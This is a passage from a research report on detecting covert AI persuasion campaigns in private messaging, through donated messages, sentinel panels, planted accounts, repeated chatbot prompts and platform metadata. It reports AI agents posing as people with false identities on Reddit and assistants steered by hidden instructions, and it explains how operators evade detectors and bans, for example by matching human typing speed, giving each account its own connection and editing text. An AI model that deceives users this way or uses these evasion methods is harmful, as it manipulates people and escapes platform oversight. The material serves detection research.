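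That study adjusted its results with a Heckman selection model, which uses survey answers to estimate how likely each person is to donate and then corrects for those who didn't. This is harder with a hidden campaign, because researchers don't know which non-donors it contacted. They can still report a range. If they believe *r* is between one half and two, an apparent rate of 0.5 percent implies a true rate of about 0.25 to 1 percent.

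Donors can also bias the result by deleting data during the review. In Wedel and colleagues' first round, 13.5 percent of donors removed something, most often usernames or text they had written themselves. They rarely removed bare links, such as a TikTok watch history. A chat with a stranger consists of names and text, so donors may be more likely to delete it. If 5 of the 20 contacted donors removed their chats, the apparent rate would fall to 0.38 percent.

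### Recognizing a campaign's messages

Once researchers have the messages, they must find the ones that try to persuade. They usually write definitions, have a language model label every message, and check a sample by hand. A common measure of agreement is Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. When Sehgal and colleagues used a model to decide whether ChatGPT had helped with a submission, its kappa against human judgements was 0.76.

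When a campaign is rare, even a very accurate classifier can flag far more unrelated chats than campaign chats. At the Indian average of 140 one-to-one chats each, 1,000 donors would supply 140,000 chats, of which about ten would come from the example campaign. A classifier that wrongly flags 1 percent of the other chats would flag about 1,400 of them. If researchers first limited the collection to chats with strangers, and that left two per donor, the same classifier would wrongly flag about 20.

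Detecting machine-written text raises the same problem, and error rates depend heavily on the detector. In 2026, Epoch AI tested three commercial detectors. Its human sample was 495 passages by 99 authors, all written before ChatGPT came out, according to The Decoder. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, tested the same three detectors and an open-source one. The open-source detector flagged up to 78 percent of human text as machine-written, according to a research brief from BFI, an economics institute at the University of Chicago. Shill and Nandi (2026), in *Attacking Only Half the Data*, tested nine detectors from academic research and cut some of the texts to 50 words, about the length of a long text message.

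| Detector | Text | Human text wrongly flagged | AI text missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | Epoch AI's passages | 0% | At most 0.7% |
| GPTZero | Epoch AI's passages | 0% | At most 0.7% |
| Originality.ai | Epoch AI's passages | 3.8% | At most 0.7% |
| Pangram | Jabarian and Imas' short texts | Generally under 1% | Generally under 1%, 2% at worst |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 50 words | 1% | 68% |
| RADAR | 50 words | 61% | 26% |

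The Pangram figures for short texts come from The Decoder, which adds that GPTZero and Originality.ai struggled with very short samples.

The AI text in Epoch AI's rows came from simple prompts. All three products missed far more AI text when the model imitated a particular author's style, and a campaign can easily tell its model to write like someone texting. Editing also makes AI text harder to detect. In Shill and Nandi's tests, a detector called Binoculars caught 74 percent of AI texts before editing and 30 percent after about a fifth of the words were replaced with synonyms.

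Researchers could get a longer sample by combining all the messages from one sender. That would help with the 1,000 sustained conversations in the example but not with the other 49,000 people, who may have received only one text. Correctly detecting AI-written text wouldn't prove a campaign existed, because job applicants, estate agents and people who are dating also use chatbots to write messages.

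### Testing for tailoring

A campaign tailors its messages if their features vary with the recipients' traits more than expected by chance, not merely if the wording differs. Researchers can check for tailoring with a permutation test.

1. They record traits of each recipient, such as age, job or housing, from a survey and not from the messages.
2. They choose features of the messages, such as whether the sender argues from rents or from hospital waiting times.
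3. They calculate how strongly a feature goes with a trait, for example how much more often renters than homeowners received the argument about rents.
4. They shuffle the messages among the recipients many times and repeat the calculation. The share of shuffles with a link at least as strong as the real one is the probability of getting such a result by luck.

Suppose that five of the ten contacted donors in a sample of 1,000 rent their homes and five own them, and that five of the ten messages make an argument about rents. If all five of those messages went to renters, the result is convincing evidence of tailoring, because only 1 of the 252 possible ways to distribute them (0.4 percent) does that. If four went to renters and one to a homeowner, luck can't be ruled out, because 26 of the 252 ways (10 percent) give renters at least four. A small sample can therefore reveal strict tailoring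 but not a looser kind.

Researchers should shuffle only within groups of people who received messages in the same language and week. Otherwise the test would count writing to Spanish speakers in Spanish as tailoring. Researchers also need to choose the features in advance or confirm the result with new donors, because if they try 20 unrelated features, on average one will pass a 5 percent threshold by luck.

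This test works best on opening messages. Later in a conversation, a recipient who owns a shop will probably mention it, and almost anyone replying would then talk about the shop. To learn whether a campaign tailors its replies unusually closely, researchers would need to compare them with replies in ordinary conversations between strangers.

Passing the test doesn't show that tailoring made the messages more persuasive. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026) reports two studies of donation appeals. In both, messages personalized for someone other than the recipient did worse than generic ones, but correctly personalized messages beat generic ones in only one study. A difference between matched and mismatched messages may therefore reflect the harm of a bad match rather than the benefit of a good one. Telling these apart requires a third group that gets a generic message.

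### The Reddit agents as a worked case

The covert AI accounts on r/ChangeMyView posted in public, so no user had to donate the messages. After the experiment became known, moderators released 1,532 of the comments. *How Far Did They Go?* used a Llama model to label these comments, which makes them a useful test of how much researchers can learn from such labels.

According to the model's labels, about 93 percent of the comments disagreed with or corrected the other person, 75 percent cited outside sources such as laws or studies, and 65 percent appealed to personal experience. In 43 percent, the account claimed an identity or experience of its own. The researchers most closely checked the labels that marked cognitive biases, such as generalizing from a single vivid case. The model's kappa against two human raters was 0.90 and 0.92, measured on the same sample the researchers had used to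 improve its instructions.

In earlier studies of people's arguments on the same forum, by contrast, most comments made no claim to authority, and agreement and disagreement were about equally common. *How Far Did They Go?* calls this difference the agents' "discursive signature". But the human figures come from other threads, so differences in topic could explain part of the difference. The researchers want to see a comparison within the same threads.

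It is harder to tell whether the comments were tailored. The experimenters had software infer some users' age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics from their posting histories, and 46 percent of the comments referred to some identity. One published example, a reply about whether teenagers seek out mental health diagnoses, counted as such a reference because it mentioned "teenagers". The user's post had raised that topic, so any reply would probably have mentioned them.

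A permutation test would have to separate the user's traits from the topic of the post. This is difficult because the archive's 1,532 comments are spread over 1,515 threads, so the agents hardly ever answered two people on the same post. The archive also doesn't label which comments came from the personalized version of the system, so they can't be compared with those from the generic version.

The signature may not help find private campaigns. The median comment was 226 words, far more than most people would text to a stranger, and the comments answered people who had asked to be contradicted. An operator who wants a stranger to keep talking has reason to make the agent agree more and ask questions. The experimenters' system also drafted 16 replies to each post and had a language model pick one, so the style partly reflects that model's choices. The models date from 2024, and an operator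 who reads the paper can instruct a newer one to cite fewer studies.

Comparing messages from different donors can help expose an operator's false identities. If an operator uses the same account to pose as a nurse to one donor and a retired soldier to another, the contradiction is better evidence of a false identity than any pattern of style. Researchers can find such a contradiction only if at least two donors heard from the same account.

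## Sentinel panels and planted accounts

Public health agencies track influenza partly through sentinel surveillance, in which a fixed group of doctors' practices reports every week how many patients have flu-like symptoms. The practices see only a small share of all cases, but because the same ones report each week, a jump in their numbers usually means that more people are ill. A sentinel panel for private persuasion would work similarly. Researchers would observe what strangers send to a standing group of consenting people, and a new campaign would show up as a change from earlier weeks.

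Researchers can also plant accounts and wait for a campaign to write to them. They can test AI assistants by asking the same questions every week and checking whether the answers change.

### Designing a panel

The panel should be a probability sample: researchers choose people at random from a list that covers nearly everyone, such as home addresses, and then persuade as many as possible to join. People who volunteer through an advertisement may receive more or fewer campaign messages than everyone else, and researchers can't tell which.

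Each panellist installs a program that reads incoming messages after the phone has decrypted them. It keeps only conversations started by a sender outside the panellist's contacts. On Android, users can let an app read their notifications, which usually include the text of new messages. iPhones are much more restrictive, so their owners might have to send screenshots.

Unlike a one-time donation, continuous capture can save a message before the panellist deletes it and keep recording a conversation after a stranger becomes a contact.

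*Creating a Live, Public Short Message Service Corpus* (2011) accepted only text messages that contributors had sent, because the people who wrote to them had not agreed to take part. *Analysing Emergent Users' Text Messages Data and Exploring its Benefits* (2018) used an Android app to process 346,455 messages from 116 students, but stored each student's words and word pairs in alphabetical order. This protects privacy but would also hide a campaign's argument, since researchers would see "rent" and "vote" without knowing how the sender had connected them.

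Panellists also answer short, regular surveys, so researchers know what each person thought before a campaign first wrote to them. Researchers recruit extra people from groups that campaigns are likely to target, such as undecided voters in close districts, and give each of these recruits less weight when estimating reach among all users.

### The nearest existing panels

The closest large example is the National Internet Observatory at Northeastern University in Boston. Stening reports in *David Lazer Discusses National Internet Observatory Project* that the US National Science Foundation gave it $15.7 million. According to the National Internet Observatory's *For Researchers*, about 10,000 people have taken part since November 2022, and 2,000 to 3,000 are active. A browser extension records which pages they visit and copies what some sites show them, and phone apps record which other apps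 they open and for how long. *Studying social experiences online with the National Internet Observatory*, a listing for an August 2026 workshop, says the data include conversations with generative AI systems.

Researchers can answer new questions quickly with a standing panel. In *Building a shared infrastructure to study the internet*, Quintana Mathé describes how the team repeated a study of partisan news in Google Search with about three times as many users. The repeat found the same pattern in a few weeks, while the original study took years.

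Keeping a panel together is harder. Quintana Mathé reports that about 21 percent of participants leave each month, on average, and that recruiting each participant costs about $50. At those rates, a panel of 2,000 would have to replace 420 people a month, for about $21,000, and only about 6 percent of the original members would be left after a year. Regular pay may help. In Velez and colleagues' paid experiment, 81 percent of participants completed the final survey after eight weeks, whereas about 62 percent would have remained at the Observatory's rate. But the participants in the paid experiment had already stayed through a four-week trial, so the least committed had probably left.

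The Observatory's participants also differ from the population. Only 7 percent are 65 or older, compared with 22 percent nationally, and 13 percent call themselves extremely liberal, compared with 5 percent in a national election survey. Many are professional survey takers. In addition, many phones save battery by stopping apps that run in the background, according to the National Internet Observatory's *FAQ*. If this happened in a message panel, researchers could mistake a stopped app for a week with few messages.

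Other projects have been smaller or shorter. The pilot study in *Rally and WebScience* (2022), which used a browser-based panel, enrolled 2,709 people over four months to study how they engaged with political and COVID-19 news. Garimella built an Android app that records what people see on Instagram and tested it with 99 people for 15 minutes each.

None of these projects monitors private messages for AI persuasion. The Observatory's ethical safeguards include avoiding private data, so it would have to change its rules to monitor them.

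### What 2,000 panellists would see

Suppose 2,000 randomly chosen users of the app join a panel before the example campaign begins. The first two rows of the table use the same formula as the tipline example, 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*, where *p* is now the share of all users affected and *n* is the number of panellists.

| Event | Expected number in the panel | Chance of at least one | Panel size for a 95% chance |
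|---|---|---|---|
| The campaign writes to a panellist (*p* = 0.01) | 20 | Nearly 100% | 299 |
| A panellist has a sustained conversation (*p* = 0.0002) | 0.4 | 33% | About 15,000 |
| Two panellists hear from the same account | 0.4 pairs | 32% | About 5,700 |

The panel would almost certainly receive some of the campaign's opening messages. But it would have a 67 percent chance of missing all the sustained conversations, where most of the persuasion probably happens.

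A panel that sees nothing can still set an upper limit. By the "rule of three", if something has happened to none of *n* randomly chosen people, researchers can be 95 percent confident that the true rate is below about 3/*n*. This follows from the formula above, because a rate of 3/*n* would give the panel about a 95 percent chance of at least one sighting. For 2,000 panellists the limit is 0.15 percent, or 7,500 of the app's users. Researchers could therefore rule out a campaign that had written to 50,000 people if no panellist received a message, but the absence of sustained conversations in the panel would not rule out the example campaign, or even one with seven times as many such conversations.

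Researchers also have to notice the 20 messages among everything else that strangers send, and comparing the count with earlier weeks helps. Suppose the panellists together normally get ten political messages a week from strangers, and the campaign adds its 20 over four weeks. The four-week total rises from 40 to 60, and a total that high would occur by chance about 0.2 percent of the time. If the panellists normally get 50 a week, the total rises from 200 to 220, which would happen by chance about 9 percent of the time. Political messages also become more common before every election, so researchers might have to read the messages and look for a shared conclusion instead of relying on the count.

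### Narrow targeting

If the panel is random, the expected number of contacts is 20 whether the campaign spreads its 50,000 messages across all users or sends them all to one group. This doesn't hold if the panel lacks the people the campaign targets.

Suppose the campaign writes only to people aged 65 or older, and they make up 22 percent of the app's users. A representative panel of 2,000 would include 440 of them, and the expected number of contacts would still be 20. A panel with the Observatory's age mix would include 140, and the expected number would be about six.

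Oversampling helps if researchers guess the target correctly. If they filled half the panel with people over 65, they would expect about 45 contacts, and their chance of seeing a sustained conversation would rise from 33 to 60 percent. But if the campaign wrote only to younger people, they would expect 13 contacts from the same panel, fewer than from a random one.

Narrow targeting makes a campaign much harder to find when it also reduces the number of people contacted. If the campaign wrote to only 1,000 carefully chosen people, a random panel of 2,000 would have a 33 percent chance of receiving at least one message. A campaign about a town council election might not need to write to more people than that.

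### Panellists who know they are being watched

Panellists must consent, so they know that researchers are reading their messages from strangers. This could easily affect how many of them reply, though it shouldn't affect how many the campaign writes to, as long as the membership list stays secret. If panellists were half as willing as other users to talk to a stranger, the expected number of sustained conversations would fall from 0.4 to 0.2, and the chance of seeing at least one would fall from 33 to 18 percent.

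Panelists may also become harder to persuade, since warnings about AI persuasion have roughly halved its effect in some experiments. Researchers could put less emphasis on politics by truthfully presenting the panel as a study of unwanted messages in general. They would still have to explain what the program records.

Letting panellists pause data collection creates another gap in the record. The Observatory's participants can keep their browsing out of the data by opening a private window, and panellists would probably want a similar option for their messages. They might use it for the personal conversations in which a stranger is winning their trust.

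### Accounts that wait for contact

A planted account can hold the long conversations that a panel is likely to miss. The best-developed examples come from research on scams. For *Victim as a Service*, Spokoyny, Vogler and colleagues (2025) created accounts on Truth Social and Bluesky for 37 fictional people, each with a life history and AI-generated selfies. The accounts liked and reposted popular content but never wrote to anyone first. When a stranger wrote to one of them, a team member checked whether the message looked like a scam, and a language model then continued the conversation.

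In seven weeks, 4,725 scam accounts made contact, and the system talked to 568 of them. Among conversations with at least ten turns, the average lasted 44 messages and nearly eight days. Scammers asked to move to another app in 63 percent of conversations, and about a third moved to WhatsApp. Those that moved had a median of 55 to 73 messages, compared with about 20 for the rest. Cryptocurrency addresses and payment accounts typically came up only after 60 to 75 messages, so anyone who saw only the opening would have missed the purpose. The language model cost about $2 a day.

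For the example campaign, planted accounts could greatly reduce the number of panellists researchers need to recruit. If the campaign picked its targets at random, it would contact about three of 299 planted accounts, the same as for 299 panellists. But only 2 percent of the people it contacts have a sustained conversation with it, while a planted account can always reply. Researchers could therefore expect up to three sustained conversations from 299 planted accounts, but would need about 15,000 panellists to expect as many.

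Political campaigns seldom pick targets at random. Defend Our Courts texted voters it had identified as undecided, and a fictional person isn't on the voter roll. Planted accounts are more likely to attract a campaign that finds its targets through their posts or group memberships.

Planted accounts also allow a better test of tailoring. Researchers could randomly make half of the fictional people renters and half homeowners, then compare the messages each group receives. Any consistent difference would be a response to the profiles. Spokoyny and colleagues saw signs of tailoring when a scammer mentioned the Baltimore Ravens, a football team, to a fictional sports fan from Baltimore. The comparison would need at least a couple of dozen contacts, which would take more than 2,000 accounts at a contact rate of 1 percent.

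Researchers can't use planted accounts to estimate how many real people a campaign reaches, because they design the accounts to attract strangers. They also can't use them to test whether the campaign's arguments persuade voters, because the accounts are run by a language model posing as a voter.

### Writing to the sender first

Researchers can contact accounts that have already been reported as suspicious instead of waiting for a message from them. Pitumpe and Rahmati (2026), in *Anansi*, studied job scams, in which a fake recruiter offers easy online work and eventually asks for deposits. They collected 7,028 phone numbers, nearly all from public reporting sites, and tried to message all of them. They could not start a conversation with 1,944, including 141 because of WhatsApp's restrictions. Of the rest, 1,901 replied, or 37 percent. In a similar project, Siadati, Jafarian and Jafarikhah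 (2025), in *Send to which account?*, got replies from 48.7 percent of the scammers they wrote to.

The job scammers replied to people they had never contacted. Pitumpe and Rahmati take this as a sign that scammers send messages so widely that they don't track the recipients. A campaign that tailors its messages must keep better records, so it might notice that it had never contacted the planted account. It could then ignore the account's message or behave more carefully.

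Planted accounts could still be useful for following up a tip. Suppose someone reports that a stranger steered a conversation about her landlord toward a ballot measure. Researchers could write to the stranger's account as a fictional nurse and see whether that conversation ends up at the same measure. One such result wouldn't prove much, because a sincere volunteer might also bring up the measure with everyone. A scammer eventually asks for money, but a political conversation may never include such a clear sign. Researchers would need to find the same pattern in several accounts whose owners claim to be unconnected.

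### Repeated test prompts

An assistant that steers its users never contacts strangers, so researchers have to start conversations with it themselves. Velez and colleagues suggest asking it repeated questions. This would reveal a broad push to the left or right more easily than a push on one issue, because a broad push would change more of the answers.

In one audit, the research group ISD collected 2,400 answers to questions about the 2026 midterms, 400 from each model. A single audit like this can reveal errors or a lean, but it can't show change without earlier answers for comparison. Metaxa and Engler (2026) point out in *We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information* that researchers can't go back and find out what a chatbot would have answered last year.

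Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2025), in *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election*, put more than 12,000 questions to 12 models from July to November 2024, most of them daily. To help explain any change, they included several kinds of question:

- Questions about the current campaign, whose answers might change because of the news.
- Questions about the past or about election procedures, whose answers should change only if the model does.
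- Questions about mathematics, medicine and general knowledge, which should reveal a general update.

If an assistant's account of a past tax debate changes while its answers to math questions stay the same, something specific to politics may have changed. Cen and colleagues found both gradual and sudden shifts. Some matched updates the companies had announced, and others had no known explanation. Their project cost $33,482, plus $11,300 in credits from OpenAI and Google.

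Researchers must ask each question many times because a chatbot's answers vary even when nothing has changed. Metaxa and Engler recommend 15 to 25 repetitions. If a hidden instruction affects one answer in ten, a single test would miss it 90 percent of the time, while 15 tests would have a 79 percent chance of producing at least one affected answer and 25 tests a 93 percent chance. Researchers would then have to show that such answers had become more common.

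Monitoring many topics creates false alarms. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) presents AI Watchman, a system that tracks when chatbots refuse to answer on 421 topics. If researchers tested each topic every week and flagged any change that chance would produce 5 percent of the time, they would get about 21 false alarms a week. Requiring a change to last several weeks would reduce these but hide short episodes. Metaxa and Engler, of the AI Watchman project, describe a possible short episode in September 2025, when GPT-5 seemed to refuse more questions about abortion and returned to normal a week later.

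### Changes that reach only some users

These audits work best when a company changes its assistant for everyone. Cen and colleagues questioned the models through APIs, which software developers use, but a company can give its consumer app different instructions. They left out consumer chatbots partly because past chats could affect the answers, and avoiding this would have required new accounts every day.

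New accounts solve that problem, but they start with an empty "memory", so they can't show what a long-time user sees. Hagar (2026), in *From Benchmarks to Behaviors*, measured how much memory, the short notes an assistant keeps about a user, can change which sources it cites. In 3,000 trials, six models answered questions about the midterms using fixed search results, while Hagar varied the notes. A note that the user liked a particular publisher raised the chance of that publisher appearing among the first three cited sources by 33 to 39 percentage points. A note that the user distrusted mainstream media shifted the cited sources to the political right and raised citations of sources with misinformation or conspiracy claims by 6.3 points.

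A company could limit deliberate steering in the same way, for example to users in one state or those with months of chat history. If it steered 1 percent of users, a set of 50 test accounts that resembled random users would have only about a 40 percent chance of including at least one affected account.

With permission from a sentinel panel, researchers could take questions the panellists had asked their assistants, put them to a new account and compare the answers. A difference wouldn't prove the company was steering anyone, because Hagar's notes changed the answers without any instruction to persuade. It would be more suspicious if panellists with very different histories all got answers that leaned the same way on one issue.

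### The ethics and rules of fake personas

Planted accounts deceive the people who write to them. The university ethics board for Spokoyny and colleagues' study approved the deception and waived informed consent. To limit the risk, the researchers waited for others to write first, stopped when the other person stopped, and had a human approve the first ten exchanges. They ended any conversation that did not clearly look like a scam and removed names and contact details from the transcripts.

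These safeguards are harder to apply to political persuasion. Almost nobody has a legitimate reason to run a romance scam, although many of the people who write the messages are trafficking victims. Someone who argues about a ballot measure may be a volunteer acting legally. A planted account would waste the volunteer's time and add a fictional voter's worries to the campaign's records. Having the planted account write first to a reported sender is riskier still, because some people who report a message will be wrong about who sent it.

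Large platforms generally forbid fake accounts, including those that researchers run. Spokoyny and colleagues gave each fictional person a separate internet address to avoid bans and used an outside service to pass phone verification. A covert campaign would do much the same, so a platform that removes the campaign's accounts may remove the researchers' too. Researchers could ask the platform for permission, but then the platform could decide which campaigns they study.

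Test accounts on an assistant raise fewer ethical problems because they deceive a company's software rather than a person, but they can still break the company's terms. Metaxa and Engler expect that some AI companies may threaten legal action, as some social media companies have. They want legislators to protect researchers who audit AI models or study their users. Such a law might not cover fictional voters on a messaging app.

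## What messaging platforms can infer from metadata

Every message on an app passes through its provider's servers, so the provider can observe all 500 accounts in the example campaign and all 50,000 people they write to, without recruiting a panel or planting accounts. But if the app uses end-to-end encryption, the provider can use only metadata and the messages that recipients report.

### What each service records

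WhatsApp's European privacy policy, which took effect on July 2, lists the data the company collects (WhatsApp, 2026). Every account needs a phone number. The app sends the company the phone's model, mobile network, battery level and IP address, which indicates the internet connection and its rough location. The company also collects the times at which people send and receive messages, who has blocked whom, and which senders outside a person's address book have contacted them. It processes whether someone is typing because the app shows this to the other person in the chat.

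WhatsApp could use these records to work out how quickly an account writes to new people, how many of them are strangers, and how many reply or block it. A campaign that registers as a business may reveal more because Meta can read some business chats. WhatsApp also limits how many marketing messages businesses can send to one person. The example campaign avoids both this exposure and the limit because its accounts pose as ordinary people.

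Signal keeps far less. It explains on *Government Requests*, the page where it publishes legal demands for user data, that it could answer a 2016 subpoena only with the time a user registered and the date the user last connected. In March 2026 Signal published a subpoena that asked for little more than these two facts about 37 phone numbers. Someone investigating the example campaign would get the same two facts about each of the 500 accounts. These would be revealing if all the accounts had registered on the same afternoon, but Signal couldn't tell the investigator whom any of them had written to.

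Telegram stores ordinary chats on its servers, and its algorithms may scan them for spam, according to ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms. Telegram may also keep users' IP addresses, devices and past usernames for up to 12 months, according to a clause that ConductAtlas reproduces. Too Long Didn't Read's *Privacy Policy* (2026), which compares versions of Telegram's terms, describes how Telegram rates which people each user messages most so that it can suggest them in search. Telegram stores no messages from secret chats and soon loses the record of who wrote to whom in them, according to another clause on ConductAtlas.

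Phone carriers can read ordinary text messages, but each handles only the texts its own customers send or receive, so the recipients' carriers may each see only part of a campaign.

### What a report hands over

A recipient can show an end-to-end encrypted message to the provider, because the recipient's phone has already decrypted the text and the report button sends a copy. According to WhatsApp's *How to block and report someone*, the company receives the last five messages from the reported sender, with the sender's ID and the time and type of message, and doesn't notify the sender. Meta's *Report a message or conversation on Messenger* describes a similar procedure for encrypted chats.

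When a user reports a sender in Google Messages on Android, the app sends Google the last ten incoming messages and may also send the latest one to the phone carrier. According to *Improving first impressions on Signal* (jimio, 2021), Signal's reports contain only the phone number that started the conversation and a one-time message ID. Signal can therefore count complaints about a sender but can't check what the sender wrote.

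| Service | Can the provider read ordinary chats? | Main metadata | What a report adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| WhatsApp | No | Phone number, device, IP address, message times, contact from strangers, blocks | Sender's last five messages |
| Signal | No | Dates of registration and last connection | Sender's number and a message ID |
| Telegram | Yes, except secret chats | IP address, devices, past usernames, frequent contacts | The reported messages |
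| Text messages | Yes, the carrier can | Sender, recipient, time | On Google Messages, sender's last ten messages |

Google's reports leave out the recipient's replies, and WhatsApp mentions only the sender's messages. This makes tailoring hard to recognize, because a reviewer might read an argument about rent without seeing the earlier message in which the recipient complained about her landlord.

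Pressing a report button takes less effort than contacting a tipline, and WhatsApp displays one when a stranger first writes. If 2 percent of the people contacted used it, the example campaign would attract about 1,000 reports. Each account writes to 100 people, so each would have an 87 percent chance of being reported at least once. At the 0.1 percent rate from the tipline example, the chance would be 10 percent.

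Providers differ in how they handle complaints about polite messages. Under Telegram's *Spam FAQ*, any private message can count as spam if the recipient doesn't want it, even "a simple 'hello'". But moderators check the reports and, according to an undated Telegram support page, decline most of them.

### From registration to a ban

WhatsApp's *Stopping Abuse* (2019) explains how the company looks for bulk and automated messaging. The company has probably changed the details since then, but the paper describes the kinds of checks an account in the example campaign would have to get past.

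Software first turns the account's behaviour into numbers, called features, such as how fast it sends messages and how many people have reported it. WhatsApp automatically bans an account that tries to send 100 messages in 15 seconds, five minutes after registering. But an account in the example that spreads its 100 opening messages over four weeks writes to only three or four new people a day. That is closer to a case WhatsApp calls less obvious, in which a new account writes to dozens of people who don't have its number, and the sender could be a spammer or someone telling friends about a new phone number.

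To decide such cases, WhatsApp looks for links to other accounts. It bans accounts that send too many messages, so campaigns spread their work over many. WhatsApp checks whether anyone has recently abused a similar phone number and whether known abusers have used the same computer network.

A machine-learning model then combines hundreds of these features to predict whether the account will be banned. WhatsApp trains the model on accounts it has already labelled as abusive or normal. Such a model is best at finding accounts that resemble those WhatsApp has caught before. If WhatsApp had never caught an AI agent that sends polite political messages, it would have labelled any such agents in its training data as normal.

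Analysts review unusual cases, and other staff handle appeals. If nobody has reported an account on an encrypted service, an analyst has only the same metadata that the software used.

WhatsApp bans accounts it judges abusive, while other services use milder penalties. Signal can make a suspicious sender solve a puzzle, such as a CAPTCHA, before sending more messages. One person could solve 500 of these puzzles by hand. Telegram stops a limited account from messaging new strangers but lets it reply to anyone who writes to it and message people it has talked to before. In the example campaign, this would prevent further opening messages but allow the sustained conversations to continue.

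### Millions of bans

In early 2019 WhatsApp was banning about two million accounts a month, roughly a fifth of them at registration. Meta's *Scam Protection Center* now reports tens of millions a month. India requires WhatsApp to publish monthly figures for the country. NDTV reported the figures for June 2025, and Republic World's *WhatsApp's Crackdown Intensifies* reported those for April 2026. Security Affairs' *WhatsApp cracks down on 6.8M scam accounts in global takedown* quotes Meta's total for accounts linked to scam centres.

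| Bans | Accounts | Banned without a complaint |
|---|---|---|
| Worldwide, early 2019 | Over 2 million a month | Over 75% (no recent report) |
| Linked to scam centres, January–June 2025 | Over 6.8 million | Not reported |
| India, June 2025 | Over 9.8 million | About 20% |
| India, April 2026 | 5.47 million | About 25% |

The Indian percentages are much lower than the worldwide one from 2019. WhatsApp may count them differently, since an account whose only complaint is old would count as having no recent report but not as having no complaints. If the Indian figures mean what they appear to, most bans there follow a complaint, and a campaign that annoys few people would be much less likely to be banned than an ordinary spammer.

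These totals are a poor measure of how many people the accounts reached. Meta stated that it had removed scam-centre accounts before the scammers could use them, and accounts banned at registration have not messaged anyone. The totals also don't separate political persuasion from fraud and spam. Meta publishes adversarial threat reports separately, and the latest came out on March 11, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026).

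The figures also don't measure how often WhatsApp bans innocent people. In June 2025 it received 16,069 appeals about bans in India and took action on 756 accounts, or about 0.008 percent of the number it banned that month. The true share of mistaken bans could be much higher, because many people may get a new number instead of appealing. The 0.008 percent also isn't a false positive rate, which would be the share of innocent accounts that WhatsApp banned.

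### Which signals survive tailoring

Personalized wording defeats a provider's checks for repeated text just as it defeats a tipline's. Limits on forwarding don't help either. WhatsApp (2018) tested a limit for six months and then, in January 2019, stopped all users from forwarding a message to more than five chats at once. Forwarding fell significantly, but the limit doesn't affect a campaign that writes a new message for each person.

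A campaign's contact pattern is harder to disguise, because it has to write to strangers. Each account in the example writes to 100 strangers and has a sustained conversation with only two. An ordinary person's contacts also tend to know one another, while a campaign's targets mostly don't. The operator could have the accounts message one another to look more sociable, but a provider that caught one could then use those messages to find the others.

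Tailoring messages also doesn't hide shared infrastructure. The campaign needs 500 phone numbers and a way to connect 500 accounts to the internet. A platform can detect accounts from their phone numbers even when the messages look ordinary. Dunya News' *Meta shuts down 176,000 WhatsApp accounts on PTA's request* (2026) reports that Meta closed the accounts in November 2026 at the request of Pakistan's telecoms regulator. Accounts on deactivated or recycled numbers had become a major source of fraud there.

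Timing can also reveal an agent even when its messages are tailored to each recipient, although operators can easily change it. An agent that answers as quickly at three in the morning as at noon doesn't behave like a person, but its operator can program it to stop replying overnight. In 2019 WhatsApp also looked for accounts that sent messages without ever showing the typing indicator, since many spammers couldn't fake it. An agent that types into the ordinary app would pass that check.

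### Why most flags would be wrong

The app in the example has 5 million accounts, and only 500 belong to the campaign. Suppose the provider builds a detector that finds 90 percent of the campaign's accounts and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of the others.

- Campaign accounts flagged: 500 × 0.90 = 450
- Innocent accounts flagged: 4,999,500 × 0.001 = about 5,000
- Share of flags that are right: 450 ÷ 5,450 = about 8 percent

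If the provider banned every flagged account, it would cut off 11 innocent people for each campaign account. For even half the flags to be correct, it would have to reduce the false positive rate to about 0.009 percent, or one in 11,000 innocent accounts.

A second signal, even a weaker one, can greatly reduce the number of innocent accounts flagged. Suppose it picks out 80 percent of campaign accounts and 1 percent of innocent ones, and the provider acts only on accounts that trigger both signals. That leaves 360 campaign accounts and about 50 innocent ones, so 88 percent of the flags are correct. However, the provider now misses 140 campaign accounts instead of 50.

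The same calculation is simpler with odds. Before any test, the odds that an account belongs to the campaign are about 1 to 10,000. Each signal multiplies the odds by its detection rate divided by its false positive rate, which is 900 for the first (0.90 ÷ 0.001) and 80 for the second (0.80 ÷ 0.01). Multiplying 1/10,000 by 900 and 80 gives 7.2, or odds of about 7 to 1.

This works only if the two signals' errors are independent. A delivery firm might message many strangers and also run all its phones on one office network, so it could trigger both signals. If a fifth of the 5,000 innocent accounts triggered both, 1,000 would still be flagged, and only 26 percent of the flags would be correct.

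Providers can also look for groups of flagged accounts. Suppose the campaign runs its accounts on ten computer networks, with 50 on each alongside 950 ordinary users. A network of 1,000 ordinary users would have one flagged account on average, while each of the campaign's networks would have about 46. If mistakes are again assumed to be independent, the chance of ten or more flags on a network with only ordinary users is about one in nine million. A detector whose individual flags are usually wrong could therefore identify all ten campaign networks, and about 98 percent of its flags on those networks would be right.

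The operator can prevent this by giving each account its own internet connection, as Spokoyny and colleagues did for their fictional scam victims. That makes the campaign more expensive, but it leaves the provider with 450 correct flags among 5,000 wrong ones.

### Writing at human speed

In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiment, the debaters would have needed almost nine minutes to write one of the AI's usual 294-word replies. If an account regularly sends that much text within a second, a provider can tell from the timing and size of its messages, without reading them, that it is automated. A covert operator therefore has a good reason to slow its agent down.

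The AI lost its advantage over the debaters when it had to match their speed and length. Even at that slower speed, it would be far cheaper than hiring debaters.

An operator might try to keep the advantage by waiting nine minutes and then sending all 294 words. The speed would look human, although few people send strangers texts that long. The experiment limited speed and length together, so nobody knows whether this would work.

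Writing at human speed would hardly limit the size of the campaign. At the debaters' 95 seconds per message, each account could write to its 100 targets in under three hours, and would then have only two sustained conversations to maintain. To stop such campaigns, a provider would do better to limit how many strangers an account can contact than how fast it can write.

### What the provider still can't tell

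Once a provider has identified a campaign's accounts, it can count the people they wrote to, which a tipline or panel can't do. The 450 accounts that the detector finds would have written to about 45,000 people and held about 900 sustained conversations. But the provider has to remove the false alarms first. If the 5,000 innocent accounts flagged had also written to 100 people each, the count would be 545,000, about 11 times the campaign's true reach.

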